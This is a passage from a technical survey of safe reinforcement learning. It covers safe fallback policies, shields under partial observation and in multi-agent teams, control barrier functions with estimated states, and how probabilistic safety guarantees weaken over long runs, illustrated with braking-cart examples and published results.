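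An agent can learn with a stronger safety guarantee if it has a safe policy to fall back on than if it only knows that one exists. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), an agent that starts with a strictly safe policy can, with high probability, stay within the cost limit throughout learning. If it knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost would be, it can keep its total violation bounded but not at zero.

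SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres. In five repetitions, it kept costs within the limit during training and roughly doubled the fallback's reward. In a simulated task, it used camera images to learn to swing up a pole and again met the limit. The proof doesn't cover the image task, because it assumes that the agent observes the state. Little of the state may have been hidden, though, because the agent received three consecutive images at a time, which can show how fast the pole is moving.

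When more of the state is hidden, both parts of SOOPER's sum become uncertain. A robot that can't feel a scrape on its rear bumper doesn't know its cost so far. It also has to estimate the fallback's future cost from the worst state it could be in. Both problems make the fallback take over sooner. The fallback may need information too. Driving back to the charger fails if the robot is lost, whereas braking works for the cart at any distance from which it can still stop.

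SOOPER's proof also relies on resetting the agent after each episode. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its agent learns in one continuous run and always keeps a plan that ends in a known safe set under every model that still fits the data. But the agent measures the state at every step, and without these measurements it might not know whether it is back in the safe set.

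### When the state is hidden too

Carr and colleagues' shielded agents learned safely under partial observation, but the researchers supplied the list of possible transitions. Few published proofs cover an agent that must also learn the transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) addresses unknown dynamics and camera images, but it only limits accumulated cost.

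A hidden state can make a long safety record misleading. Suppose a robot has crossed a bridge 100 times, and each crossing lengthens a crack it can't see. If the robot could see the crack, the next crossing would start from a new state, and SafeMDP would check whether the evidence from shorter cracks extended to the longer one. Because the robot can't see it, the next crossing looks like a repeat of an action already proved safe.

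In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a limit on agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any world with computable probabilities, including partly observed ones. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected course of action has become worthwhile, so it has to keep trying everything. Provided it can't receive near-maximal rewards forever, any given event will eventually either happen or become inaccessible to it. Its own destruction is one such event, so the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

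One remedy is to have a mentor explore on the agent's behalf. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Matching the mentor is a more modest goal than acting optimally in every world, so the agent doesn't have to try everything itself.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) comes closer to a safety guarantee. It proves, roughly, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a mentor probably won't cause any event that has never happened before, unless the mentor is involved. The agent doesn't need a list of dangers, because the result covers new events of every kind, including harmless ones. But the agent's set of possible world models has to be rich enough to detect the event. The guarantee is also weaker if the agent initially considers the true world unlikely, though a long period of actions by the mentor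 can reduce this problem.

### When teammates are learning

The proofs for returning, growing a safe set and using a fallback all assume that the rules of the world stay the same. An agent's teammates are part of its world, and their behaviour changes as they learn. Suppose cart 1 has crossed the junction safely 1,000 times because cart 2 always waited. If cart 2 then updates its policy and stops waiting, the same action by cart 1 can cause a crash.

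Changes in teammates' behavior affect each kind of prior knowledge. A teammate may park across the only route home. Measurements of danger at the junction were taken when teammates behaved differently, so a narrow confidence interval may no longer contain the true value. Braking may no longer be a safe fallback if the car behind has learned to follow more closely.

Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, solve this problem by having agents take turns. In a potential game, a single function tracks every agent's incentives: if one agent changes its policy, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's own expected reward. Teams with a shared reward are a special case. The algorithm works as follows:

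1. The agents start with a joint policy that meets the cost limit.
2. One agent looks for a better policy while the others keep theirs fixed. It faces an ordinary constrained MDP, so it can use a single-agent method that stays within the limit while exploring.
3. After every agent has had a turn, the team adopts only the change that gained its agent the most.
4. The agents repeat this until no change gains more than ε/2.

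Turn-taking also avoids the duality gap that can mislead primal-dual learning in teams. With high probability, the result is an ε-Nash policy, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy within the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples is at most

n|S|²H¹⁰ × (sum of |Aᵢ|) / (ε⁵c²) + n²H⁴/ε³

for n agents, |S| states and runs of H steps, where |Aᵢ| is the number of actions available to agent i. The margin c is the amount by which an agent can stay below the cost limit at the start of its turn.

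The bound depends on the sum of the agents' action counts, so ten agents with five actions each contribute a factor of 50 instead of almost 10 million. But the bound grows very quickly with the length of a run, H. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor H¹⁰/ε⁵ alone is 10¹⁵. With a simulator that agents can query for any state and action, this factor falls to H⁸/ε³, or 10¹¹. These are upper bounds, and Alatur and colleagues leave open whether safe exploration needs so many samples.

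The agents must all see the full state and coordinate their turns. For simplicity, the analysis also assumes they know the rewards and costs. At every turn, the learning agent needs a policy that keeps the team at least c below the limit. The guarantee covers only expected cost. Alatur and colleagues' experiments used known transitions, so they don't test whether exploration is safe in practice.

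Partial observation would undermine step 2. Teammates with fixed policies can be treated as part of an ordinary MDP only if their actions depend on a state the learner can see. If they act on private observations and memories, the learner faces an unknown POMDP.

Learned shields require less prior knowledge but give weaker guarantees. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis trained shields for teams that had no model of the environment and no safety rule. The agents learned which actions were unsafe only by taking them.

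In this method, each agent has a neural network that scores every action between 0 and 1, and the shield permits actions that score above 0.5. The network divides all its scores by the highest one, so at least one action always scores 1 and is permitted. A joint network learns to predict whether a combination of actions is safe, and its prediction can't be lower than the lowest individual score in the combination. So it can correctly predict that (Go, Go) is unsafe only if at least one cart's score for "Go" is low. If the joint network's predictions are accurate, each agent can choose separately from its own permitted actions.

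Melcer and colleagues tested the method in a grid maze and two kitchen layouts based on the game *Overcooked*, running ten trials in each. In every environment, the shielded agents' collisions fell to zero during training. In the maze, agents without a shield first learned to crash immediately, because that ended the episode and stopped the small penalty for each step. Shielded agents stopped doing this sooner. In the kitchens, shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents given a large penalty for collisions failed to learn a useful policy.

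These shields can't guarantee safety during training, because they need violations to learn from. The zero collisions after training were observed in experiments, and nobody has proved that the networks predict correctly in every state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) involves a similar trade-off with a single agent. One goal is to keep violations low during training, but the agent may have to take risks to learn how likely each outcome is.

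The learned multi-agent shields also require every state to have a safe joint action, which excludes the cart rolling towards the gate. Melcer and colleagues suggest treating actions that lead to states with no safe option as unsafe too, but they haven't tested this. The shields also need full observation. Melcer and colleagues doubt that simply adding memory to the networks would be a sound way to remove this requirement, because the link between individual and joint safety becomes more complex when agents see different things.

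## What changes when states and actions are continuous?

Every shield discussed so far removes the unsafe actions from a list. A real cart can accelerate or brake by any amount up to the limits of its motor and brakes, so its actions can't be listed. A safety rule instead defines a region of permitted actions, such as "brake at 1 m/s² or harder". An engineer can round each quantity to a grid, as Brorholt and colleagues did for their line of cars, but a grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion cells.

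A new problem with regions is that they may not overlap. Suppose a cart can brake at up to 2 m/s². One rule requires it to brake at 1 m/s² or harder because there is a gate ahead, and another limits braking to 0.5 m/s² because a second cart is following closely. Each rule alone leaves plenty of choice, but no action satisfies both.

The two rules are therefore not realizable together. Elimination prevents this in a discrete shield, but it may never finish when there are infinitely many states. Engineers often write the rules by hand instead, and must then check separately that some action always satisfies them.

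### Checking that an action always exists

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, run this check before the robot is deployed. They treat it as a game in which the environment picks any sensor readings and any contents of the shield's memory, and the shield then picks an action. The rules pass if the shield always has an action that obeys them, whatever the environment picks. This is stricter than satisfiability, which requires only that some combination of readings and action obeys the rules. The two braking rules are satisfiable because they don't conflict when the track is clear.

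Kim and colleagues write their rules in a temporal logic that can handle real numbers. In general, no algorithm can decide whether such rules are realizable, because they can refer to the previous value of a quantity, which may depend on the value before it, and so on without limit.

The check always finishes for a class of rules called the anticipation fragment, where the current values and the chosen action fully determine every future value that the rules constrain. An engineer can then rewrite a rule about the next state as a rule about the present. For a robot at position x that moves by a, "don't be in region r at the next step" becomes "don't choose an a that puts x + a in r". The rules can also involve memory, such as "don't return to this region for ten steps", if the numbers of regions and steps are finite. A robot whose wheels slip by a random amount doesn't qualify, because its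 current position and chosen move don't determine its next position.

In the main test, a wheeled robot crosses a room with unknown obstacles, using 23 distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar). One set of rules forbids turns and movements that could cause a collision at the next step. A robot that obeys only these rules often rocks back and forth in front of an obstacle, so Kim and colleagues add a loop rule that forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. This rule rounds actions to a grid, so on a coarse grid many different actions count as the same one.

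In a tight corner, the collision rules may allow only a few small movements, and the loop rule may forbid all of them. The table shows how many of 500 test episodes reached a point where the shield had no action left to allow.

| Actions remembered | Action grid of 3 | Action grid of 5 | Action grid of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The setting with 100 remembered actions and a grid of 30 looked fine in 500 test episodes, but the offline check rejected it because some possible situation, which the tests didn't find, leaves the shield without an action.

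Once the rules pass, the shield can run on the robot. When the agent proposes an action that breaks a rule, an optimiser searches for the nearest action that obeys them all, which in this task is the one that changes the robot's turning speed least. If the optimiser runs out of time, a simpler solver supplies a safe action that need not be the nearest. Kim and colleagues list the time needed to compute a safe action as an open problem.

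During training without a shield, the agent reached a 98.1% success rate and a 1.2% collision rate. Unshielded agents did worse in the separate evaluation, so their evaluation figures are the right baseline for the shielded results. Each entry below shows the success rate over 500 runs, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Loop rule added | Nearest action added |
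|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87% (3%) | 87% (0%) | 90% (0%) | 92% (0%) |
| Partly trained | 85% (4%) | 85% (0%) | 87% (0%) | 87% (0%) |
| Fully trained, lidar removed | 22% (78%) | 40% (0%) | 47% (1%) | 69% (1%) |

The collision rules prevented crashes and barely reduced the trained agents' performance. Agents trained with a Lagrangian penalty on collisions still crashed in 5–9% of runs.

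The remaining 1% of collisions in the last row are consistent with the proof. The check shows that some action always obeys the rules, but the rules refer to lidar readings, and an obstacle can fit between two beams. Kim and colleagues say that more beams would prevent these collisions.

In another test, four agents crossed a shared space in which everything was visible. The shield cut collisions from 35–49% to zero and raised success from 53–66% to 93–97%. This comparison overstates the shield's benefit, because the unshielded agents had never learned to avoid each other.

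The check may reject rules that would work in practice, because it covers every combination of readings and memory, including some that a shielded robot could never reach.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) doesn't require a formula for how the agent moves. It learns a model from camera images and uses it to simulate the agent's near future. If too many simulated futures contain a violation, the shield switches to a backup policy. By the paper's theorem, estimating the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε of the true value, with confidence 1 − δ, requires at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) simulated futures, which is 738 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

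The theorem also requires the learned model to be almost exact in every state. For n = 20, its predictions may differ from reality by at most 0.0000125 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The backup policy is learned too, so it offers no protection until it has learned to be safe. In one simulated task, the best version had 9,354 violations during a million frames of training, compared with 24,996 for a similar agent that relied on penalties alone.

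### Barrier functions and the braking cart

A barrier function h is a numerical safety margin that the controller has to keep from going negative. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, state the standard condition for a system whose state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a when the controller takes action a. In every safe state, some available action must satisfy

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0,

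where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = kh for a positive constant k. When h is large, the condition lets it fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further. A controller that always meets this condition, and whose actions don't change too abruptly from one state to the next, therefore never leaves the safe region.

Suppose a cart is x metres from a gate and moving towards it at v metres per second. Its acceleration u can be anything between −2 and 2 m/s². The obvious barrier function is h = x, but its rate of change is −v, which doesn't include u. With k = 1 per second, the condition only requires that v not exceed x. This allows the cart to move at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres from the gate, although it needs 25 metres to stop.

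High-order barrier functions deal with this by applying the condition a second time, to the margin x − v. A cart at the speed limit must then brake at v m/s². At 10 m/s, that is five times what the brakes can do, so the cart can't follow the rule.

A better barrier function subtracts the stopping distance, which is v²/4 metres for this cart:

h = x − v²/4.

Its rate of change is −v − vu/2. With k = 1, the condition for a moving cart becomes

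u ≤ 2(h/v − 1).

The table applies this to a cart moving at 4 m/s.

| Distance to gate | h | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 | 1 m/s² or less |
| 8 m | 4 | 0 or less |
| 6 m | 2 | −1 m/s² or less |
| 4 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

At h = 0, the condition requires exactly the cart's maximum braking, whatever its speed, so the rule is realizable. At 3 metres, h would be −1. The cart hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The elimination removed states like this from the discrete cart's table.

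If a learning agent proposes an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² at 8 metres, the safety filter replaces it with 0, the nearest permitted value. With several controls, finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem that computers can solve many times a second.

The guarantee depends on the braking limit being right. If a wet rail reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², a cart that starts full braking at 4 metres hits the gate at 2 m/s. If random disturbances have no upper limit, the guarantee often becomes a probability of staying safe, which falls as runs get longer.

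### Using an estimate instead of the true state

The filter needs the cart's distance and speed, but a real cart has only estimates of them. Suppose these estimates can be off by 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s. When the estimates are 6 metres and 4 m/s, the true values might be 5.5 metres and 4.2 m/s. Then h is about 1.1 instead of 2, and the filter has to brake at about 1.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

This works only if the engineer knows how wrong the estimate can be. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, get a limit on the error from data using conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Their procedure is as follows:

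1. Run the system M times and record both the true state and the estimate. Each run's score is its largest error at any sampling time.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the error radius.
3. Increase the radius slightly to cover error that builds up between samples.
4. Shrink the safe set by this radius, so that an estimate counts as safe only if every state within the radius is safe. For an obstacle, this means treating it as larger than it is.
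5. Compute a barrier function for the estimate. New measurements can shift the estimate towards an obstacle even when the robot is still, so the calculation treats these corrections as a disturbance of limited size.
6. While the robot runs, change each proposed action as little as possible to meet the barrier condition.

If the first estimate is in the region this barrier function certifies, the true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee covers a fixed length of time, and the calibration runs must be as long as the deployed one.

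With 99 calibration runs and a 5% miss rate, step 2 gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest score. The deployed run is the hundredth, and if it resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score exceeds the radius only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%.

Stricter guarantees require more runs. With 99 runs, the lowest miss rate the method can certify is 1%, and it must use the largest score to do so. Certifying a miss rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 runs.

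Because each run counts as one score, the errors within a run can depend on each other. But the runs must be exchangeable, meaning their order makes no statistical difference. If an engineer calibrates a robot on dry days and deploys it in fog, the 5% figure no longer applies. It can also fail if other drivers react differently to the deployed robot than they did during calibration.

Even the safety filter can cause this problem, because a new radius changes how the robot moves, which may change its errors. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore repeat the calibration until the radius settles.

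Calibration also requires the true state, which the robot doesn't have during use. An engineer can get the true state from a simulator or from a room with motion-capture cameras. If the robot will work in fog, the engineer has to calibrate it in fog and measure the true state with an instrument that fog doesn't affect.

The 5% is an average over all runs, so it doesn't apply to each situation separately. If 4% of runs go through a dark tunnel, the guarantee can hold even if the estimator's error exceeds the radius on every one of those runs.

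Jahanshahi and Chen demonstrate the method on a simulated robot that moves in a plane and measures its position but not its speed. From 500 calibration runs, they get a radius of 0.0742, which increases the obstacles' radius from 2 to about 2.07. The robot stayed safe in more than the guaranteed 95% of five-second runs.

Their demonstration doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions. Step 3 assumes the error grows by at most 0.0146 per second, but the simulated disturbance alone can change the speed error by 0.1 per second along each axis. The effect on the radius is probably small because the samples are only 0.02 seconds apart.

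Step 5 limits the method to fairly simple machines. Jahanshahi and Chen compute the barrier function on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, which is four in their example.

### Keeping thousands of possible states

A single estimate with a radius works poorly when the possible states are far apart. For instance, a robot that has just bumped into a wall could be at any of several walls. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, represent the robot's belief by thousands of particles, each a possible state. They move the particles according to a model of the robot and resample them after each measurement, favouring those that fit the measurement.

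The safety filter ranks the particles by the smallest safety margin each has had since the last measurement. With 8,000 particles and a 1% risk per interval, it ignores the 79 with the smallest margins and requires an action that meets the barrier condition for the other 7,921. The theorem assumes that such an action always exists.

This method doesn't need recordings of the true state, but it relies more heavily on the models of the robot and its sensors. The proof treats the particles as independent samples from the correct belief, which is only approximately true for any finite number of particles. It also assumes that a measurement never suddenly makes a safe belief unsafe. Vahs and colleagues saw no measurement do this in their tests.

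The guarantee covers each interval between measurements separately, so risk accumulates over a run. If each interval is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, a run with M intervals is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴹ. In one test, a robot had to find its position by bumping into walls. It was initially so uncertain of its position that it would move only if Vahs and colleagues allowed a 10% risk per interval. With five measurements a second for ten seconds, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the robot stayed safe in 87–97% of runs, depending on the settings.

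A safety filter can also leave an uncertain robot stuck. Vahs and colleagues therefore add a learned controller that looks for information. In the Lightdark test, the robot starts at an unknown point on a line, and its sensor works best right beside the unsafe area. In the Antenna test, it moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal without entering the unsafe area in 100 runs of each test.

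| Controller | Lightdark | Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal, with safety filter | 51% | 5% |
| Heads for the goal and gathers information, no filter | 3% | 40% |
| Heads for the goal and gathers information, with filter | 99% | 95% |
| Best tree-search planner | 56% | 0% |

In the Antenna test, the filter without information gathering kept the robot safe in 98% of runs, but the robot succeeded in only 5%. Adding information gathering raised the success rate to 95% without reducing safety. The two controllers can still conflict, for example when the only informative route passes too close to danger. Vahs and colleagues have a method that got the robot unstuck in one such case, but they don't prove that it always works.

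The system was also tested on a platform that floats on air bearings. The platform found its position by bumping into walls, while the filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles.

### Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

Suppose two carts approach each other on the same track. Each can brake at 2 m/s², so together they can reduce their closing speed w by 4 m/s every second. They need w²/8 metres to stop, which gives the barrier function

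h = gap − w²/8.

If u₁ and u₂ are the carts' accelerations towards each other and k = 1, the condition is

u₁ + u₂ ≤ 4(h/w − 1).

When the carts are 4 metres apart and closing at 4 m/s, their accelerations must add up to −2 m/s² or less. A central controller could let cart 1 keep its speed while cart 2 brakes fully. Carts that can't communicate each need their own rule, which a distributed barrier function provides by dividing the required total between them. With an equal split, each cart must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, so the sum is always −2 m/s² or less.

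As with the separate lists at the junction, the carts lose some freedom. The equal split permits only half the region of joint accelerations that a central controller could use.

The split also makes each cart depend on the other. At a gap of 2 metres, both have to brake fully to avoid a crash. If cart 2 keeps its speed, they collide at about 2.8 m/s even if cart 1 brakes fully.

A limited sensing range restricts the carts further. If each travels at 4 m/s, they need 8 metres to stop, so a sensor with a 5-metre range detects the other cart too late. To be safe with this sensor, each cart has to stay below about 3.2 m/s, even on a track that looks empty.

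A barrier function is hard to design by hand for a large group of robots among obstacles. GCBF+, which Zhang, So and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one instead. It represents the group as a graph that links each robot to the neighbours and obstacles within its sensing range, and a neural network computes each robot's barrier value from these links. A theorem guarantees safety for groups of any size if the function meets the barrier condition everywhere. Training only pushes the network to meet the condition at sampled states, so the theorem doesn't certify the trained network.

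Ahmad and colleagues write the barrier functions as explicit formulas and learn how to use them. In their traffic simulations, a learned policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, and a quadratic programme carries out the skill subject to barrier conditions. They prove that the vehicles stay safe if they always meet these conditions. But they don't prove that a vehicle always has an action within its limits that meets all the conditions.

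In five road layouts, 93–99% of vehicles reached their destinations, compared with at most 85% for learning methods without barrier functions. When Ahmad and colleagues randomly switched off the road-edge conditions half the time, success in the bottleneck layout fell from 99% to 55%. A vehicle that gets stuck also counts as a failure, so these rates don't measure safety alone.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quadratic programme with a direct formula. A learned policy gives each robot a nearby target, and a fixed controller adjusts the robot's movement towards it. The controller adds a variable to each safety constraint to track the remaining margin, and permits only movements that keep this margin at or above zero. Training took 8–10 hours, compared with more than five days for a version that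 solved a quadratic programme at every step.

Like the two carts, each pair of robots relies on both robots braking. Guo and colleagues prove that the team stays safe for all time if every robot starts safely and runs the same controller. The proof assumes continuous time and that each robot's controls can always correct all its constraints at once, which is a form of realizability. The formula also compensates for the neighbours' movements, so each robot has to know them. Because the required margin depends on speed, each robot also has to know how hard its neighbours are braking at that moment.

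Their simulations compare three versions of the system. Each entry gives the percentage of robots that stayed safe for the whole run, followed by the percentage that also reached their targets.

| Environment | Heads for the target | With safety controller | With learned policy too |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
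| LinearDrone | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

The safety controller prevented most violations, but many robots got stuck. The learned policy helped them reach their targets and made them slightly safer, perhaps because it led them into fewer difficult situations. The system trained with three robots and stayed almost perfectly safe with up to 21, while competing learned methods often failed as the number of robots grew.

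Across all six environments, 98.6–99.9% of robots stayed safe, although the theorem allows no violations. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations to three differences between the theory and the simulation. In the simulation, the controller updates at intervals instead of continuously, each robot considers only its nearest neighbours, and its sensors don't detect everything. If controllers update ten times a second, two robots closing at 4 m/s get 0.4 metres closer between updates, so an engineer has to add at least that much to the safety margin.

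## How do guarantees weaken over long runs?

A controller that updates ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. The cart's shield protects the last step as well as the first, because every permitted action leads to a state from which the cart can still stay safe. Shields that track belief supports have the same property, since the elimination covers every support that can arise.

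Barrier functions can also give permanent safety when there is no noise. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) recounts the argument for a controller that acts in steps. At each step, the controller must keep the safety margin h at or above α times its previous value, for a fixed α between 0 and 1. After k steps the margin is at least αᵏh(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. This lower limit may shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

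These guarantees hold only while the model is correct, and the model is more likely to be wrong at some point in a longer run. If the real cart makes a transition missing from the model once every million steps on average, at least one such transition occurs in about 1% of 10,000-step runs but 63% of million-step runs.

### Adding up small risks

If the probability of failure at each step is δ, whatever happened in earlier steps, the probability of completing H steps without failure is (1 − δ)ᴴ. With the earlier example's risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of no failure. Raising that chance to 99% requires reducing δ to 1 − 0.99^(1/10,000), or about one in a million.

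This formula can underestimate the risk if δ is only an average over all runs. Suppose one of ten doors in a corridor, chosen at random, closes on anything that passes. Each door has a 10% chance of being the faulty one, so the formula gives a robot that goes through all ten a 65% chance of an accident, when an accident is actually certain.

The union bound avoids this mistake by adding the risks. The probability of at least one failure is at most Hδ, however the failures depend on each other. For the ten doors this gives 100%, which is correct. For 10,000 steps with a risk of one in a million each, it gives 1%, almost the same as the formula's result.

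The union bound never understates the risk of failure over a run, but it can greatly overstate it. If a badly fitted camera makes a robot fail at every step in 1% of runs, and the robot never fails otherwise, the risk of failure over 100 steps is 1%. The union bound gives 100% because it adds up the 1% risk at each step.

### Noise with no upper limit

Engineers often model disturbances with a normal distribution, in which very large values are rare but always possible. Suppose a robot has to stay within 1 metre of the centre of a path. At each step, an ideal controller returns it to the exact centre, and then a gust moves it sideways by a random distance with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Each gust has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of pushing the robot off the path. At ten steps a second, the robot leaves the path after two days on average. No controller can do better, because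 it has to act before each gust occurs.

Cosner and colleagues note that a system whose disturbances have no size limit eventually leaves any bounded safe region with probability one, because at every step there is some fixed chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system out from wherever it is.

Real gusts have a limit. If an engineer can show that no gust will move the robot more than 90 centimetres, the ideal controller keeps it on the path forever. The hard guarantee depends on that limit being correct.

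### A false theorem about permanent safety

In 2021, Andrew Clark published a theorem in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* that seemed to guarantee that a continuously moving system would stay safe forever with probability one, despite unlimited noise. The condition was that the controller always keep the average rate of change of the barrier function h at or above −h.

Clark and Fan (2023) refuted the theorem in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, using the example of an uncontrolled particle. The particle moves along a line by Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that is equally likely to go either way, and is safe while its position x is at least 0. With h = x, the average rate of change of h is 0, which is above −h whenever x is positive. The particle therefore meets the condition, but nothing keeps it in the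 safe region. If it starts at x = 1 and its position has a variance of 1 after one second, it has a 32% chance of crossing 0 in that second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds.

The condition works without noise because it lets h fall only slowly near zero. With noise, it limits only the average movement, and random movements near the boundary can be as large as anywhere else.

The original proof split time into intervals that ended whenever the margin crossed a chosen level, and checked them one by one. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses that level infinitely many times. The intervals after that all have zero length, so the proof never gets past the first crossing.

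So and colleagues repaired the condition by adding a term for the noise:

(average rate of change of h) − σ²/h ≥ −h² α(h),

where σ is the strength of the noise in h and α is now an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Close to the boundary the right-hand side is almost zero, so the controller has to push the system away at a speed of about σ²/h. For σ² = 0.01 m²/s, this is 1 m/s at a distance of 1 centimetre and 10 m/s at 1 millimetre. A robot with a top speed can't follow this rule all the way to the boundary unless the noise dies away there.

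Even an unlimited push may not be enough if it grows too slowly near the boundary. A system with constant noise can still reach the boundary if its push grows like 1/√h, as So and colleagues prove. A push of σ²/(2h) or more prevents this.

Five later papers had used the false theorem's guarantee. In *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’* (2025), Clark agreed that the theorem was incorrect and gave a corrected proof of a related theorem about reciprocal barrier functions. These functions grow to infinity at the boundary and so require the stronger push.

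Vahs and colleagues' particle-based filter uses reciprocal barrier functions, so it needs this push too. In their test on a line, the noise is so weak that a robot with a top speed of 10 units per second would be too slow only within about 0.00001 units of the boundary. The theoretical problem remains, but it probably has little effect in that test.

### Guarantees for a fixed number of steps

A more modest aim is to limit the probability of failure within K steps. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, start from a known bound of this kind. If the controller keeps the average next value of h at or above αh, and h can never exceed B, the probability of leaving the safe region within K steps is at most

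1 − αᴷ h(x₀)/B.

With α = 0.999 and the largest possible starting margin, the upper bound on the probability of a safety violation is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. Without noise, the same α would guarantee permanent safety. Fushimi and colleagues get tighter bounds by applying the argument to a suitable function of h instead of h.

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, require every safe state to have an action that meets the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − δ. Each step has a new, independent disturbance, so they can multiply these probabilities to guarantee safety over H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. When they estimate the disturbances from data, they also need the union bound, because the controller uses the same dataset at every step and a misleading dataset can cause errors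 at many steps.

One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor. With δ = 0.1 and a 1% chance per step that the data mislead the controller, the method guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, with 80% confidence. The robot failed much less often than this bound allows. On a real, slippery ramp, one version of the filter kept the robot inside the corridor in four of five runs, while a filter that ignored the disturbances consistently failed.

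Longer guarantees can also require far more data. One version of the filter chooses an action that would have been safe under every recorded disturbance. It used 113 recordings for the simulated corridor. By the formula that gave this number, guaranteeing 99% safety over 10,000 steps with 99% confidence would take about 30 million recordings, and the controller would have to check its action against all of them at every step.

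Another approach controls the long-term probability of safety directly. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, compute F, the probability that the system will stay safe for a chosen length of time from its current state. Their controller constrains F much as barrier-function methods constrain h. If the target is 90%, the controller lets F fall slowly on average when F is 95%, but not when F is 90%. An engineer can estimate F in advance from simulated runs, so the controller doesn't have to simulate the future at every step.

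In a simulation with a 90% target, this method kept the average of F close to 0.9, while it fell under three other methods. The theorem assumes accurate knowledge of the state and a controller that can always meet the condition. Once the system has left the safe region, F is zero and no small correction can raise it.

The time that F covers also matters. If F covers all the time left until a fixed end, the guarantee applies to the whole run. If F always covers the next ten seconds, each ten-second window can have its own 10% risk. An hour contains 360 such windows, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on the risk over the whole hour.

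### How discounting hides late failures

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of a violation at the start. A robot that follows the rule for 500 steps and then breaks it at every step forever has a discounted cost of 0.66, which is lower than the cost of 1 for a robot that breaks the rule only once, at the first step.

Other ways of measuring safety over a run miss different problems. The table compares four robots over runs of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each violation.

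| When the robot breaks the rule | Discounted cost | Undiscounted cost | Chance of any violation | Highest chance at any one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, in 1% of runs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Step 500, in every run | 0.007 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Any step, with an independent 0.1% chance each time | 0.10 | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| Every step, in 0.1% of runs | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The robot that fails in every run looks the safest when cost is discounted. Without discounting, it no longer looks the safest, but its cost doesn't distinguish it from the two robots below it. The third robot would meet a limit on the risk at each step, even though it fails in most runs. Vahs and colleagues warn against confusing such a limit with a guarantee for the whole run.

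An engineer who limits the undiscounted cost per episode also has to choose the episode's length. A limit of 0.05 per 100-step episode allows an average of five violations in 10,000 steps.

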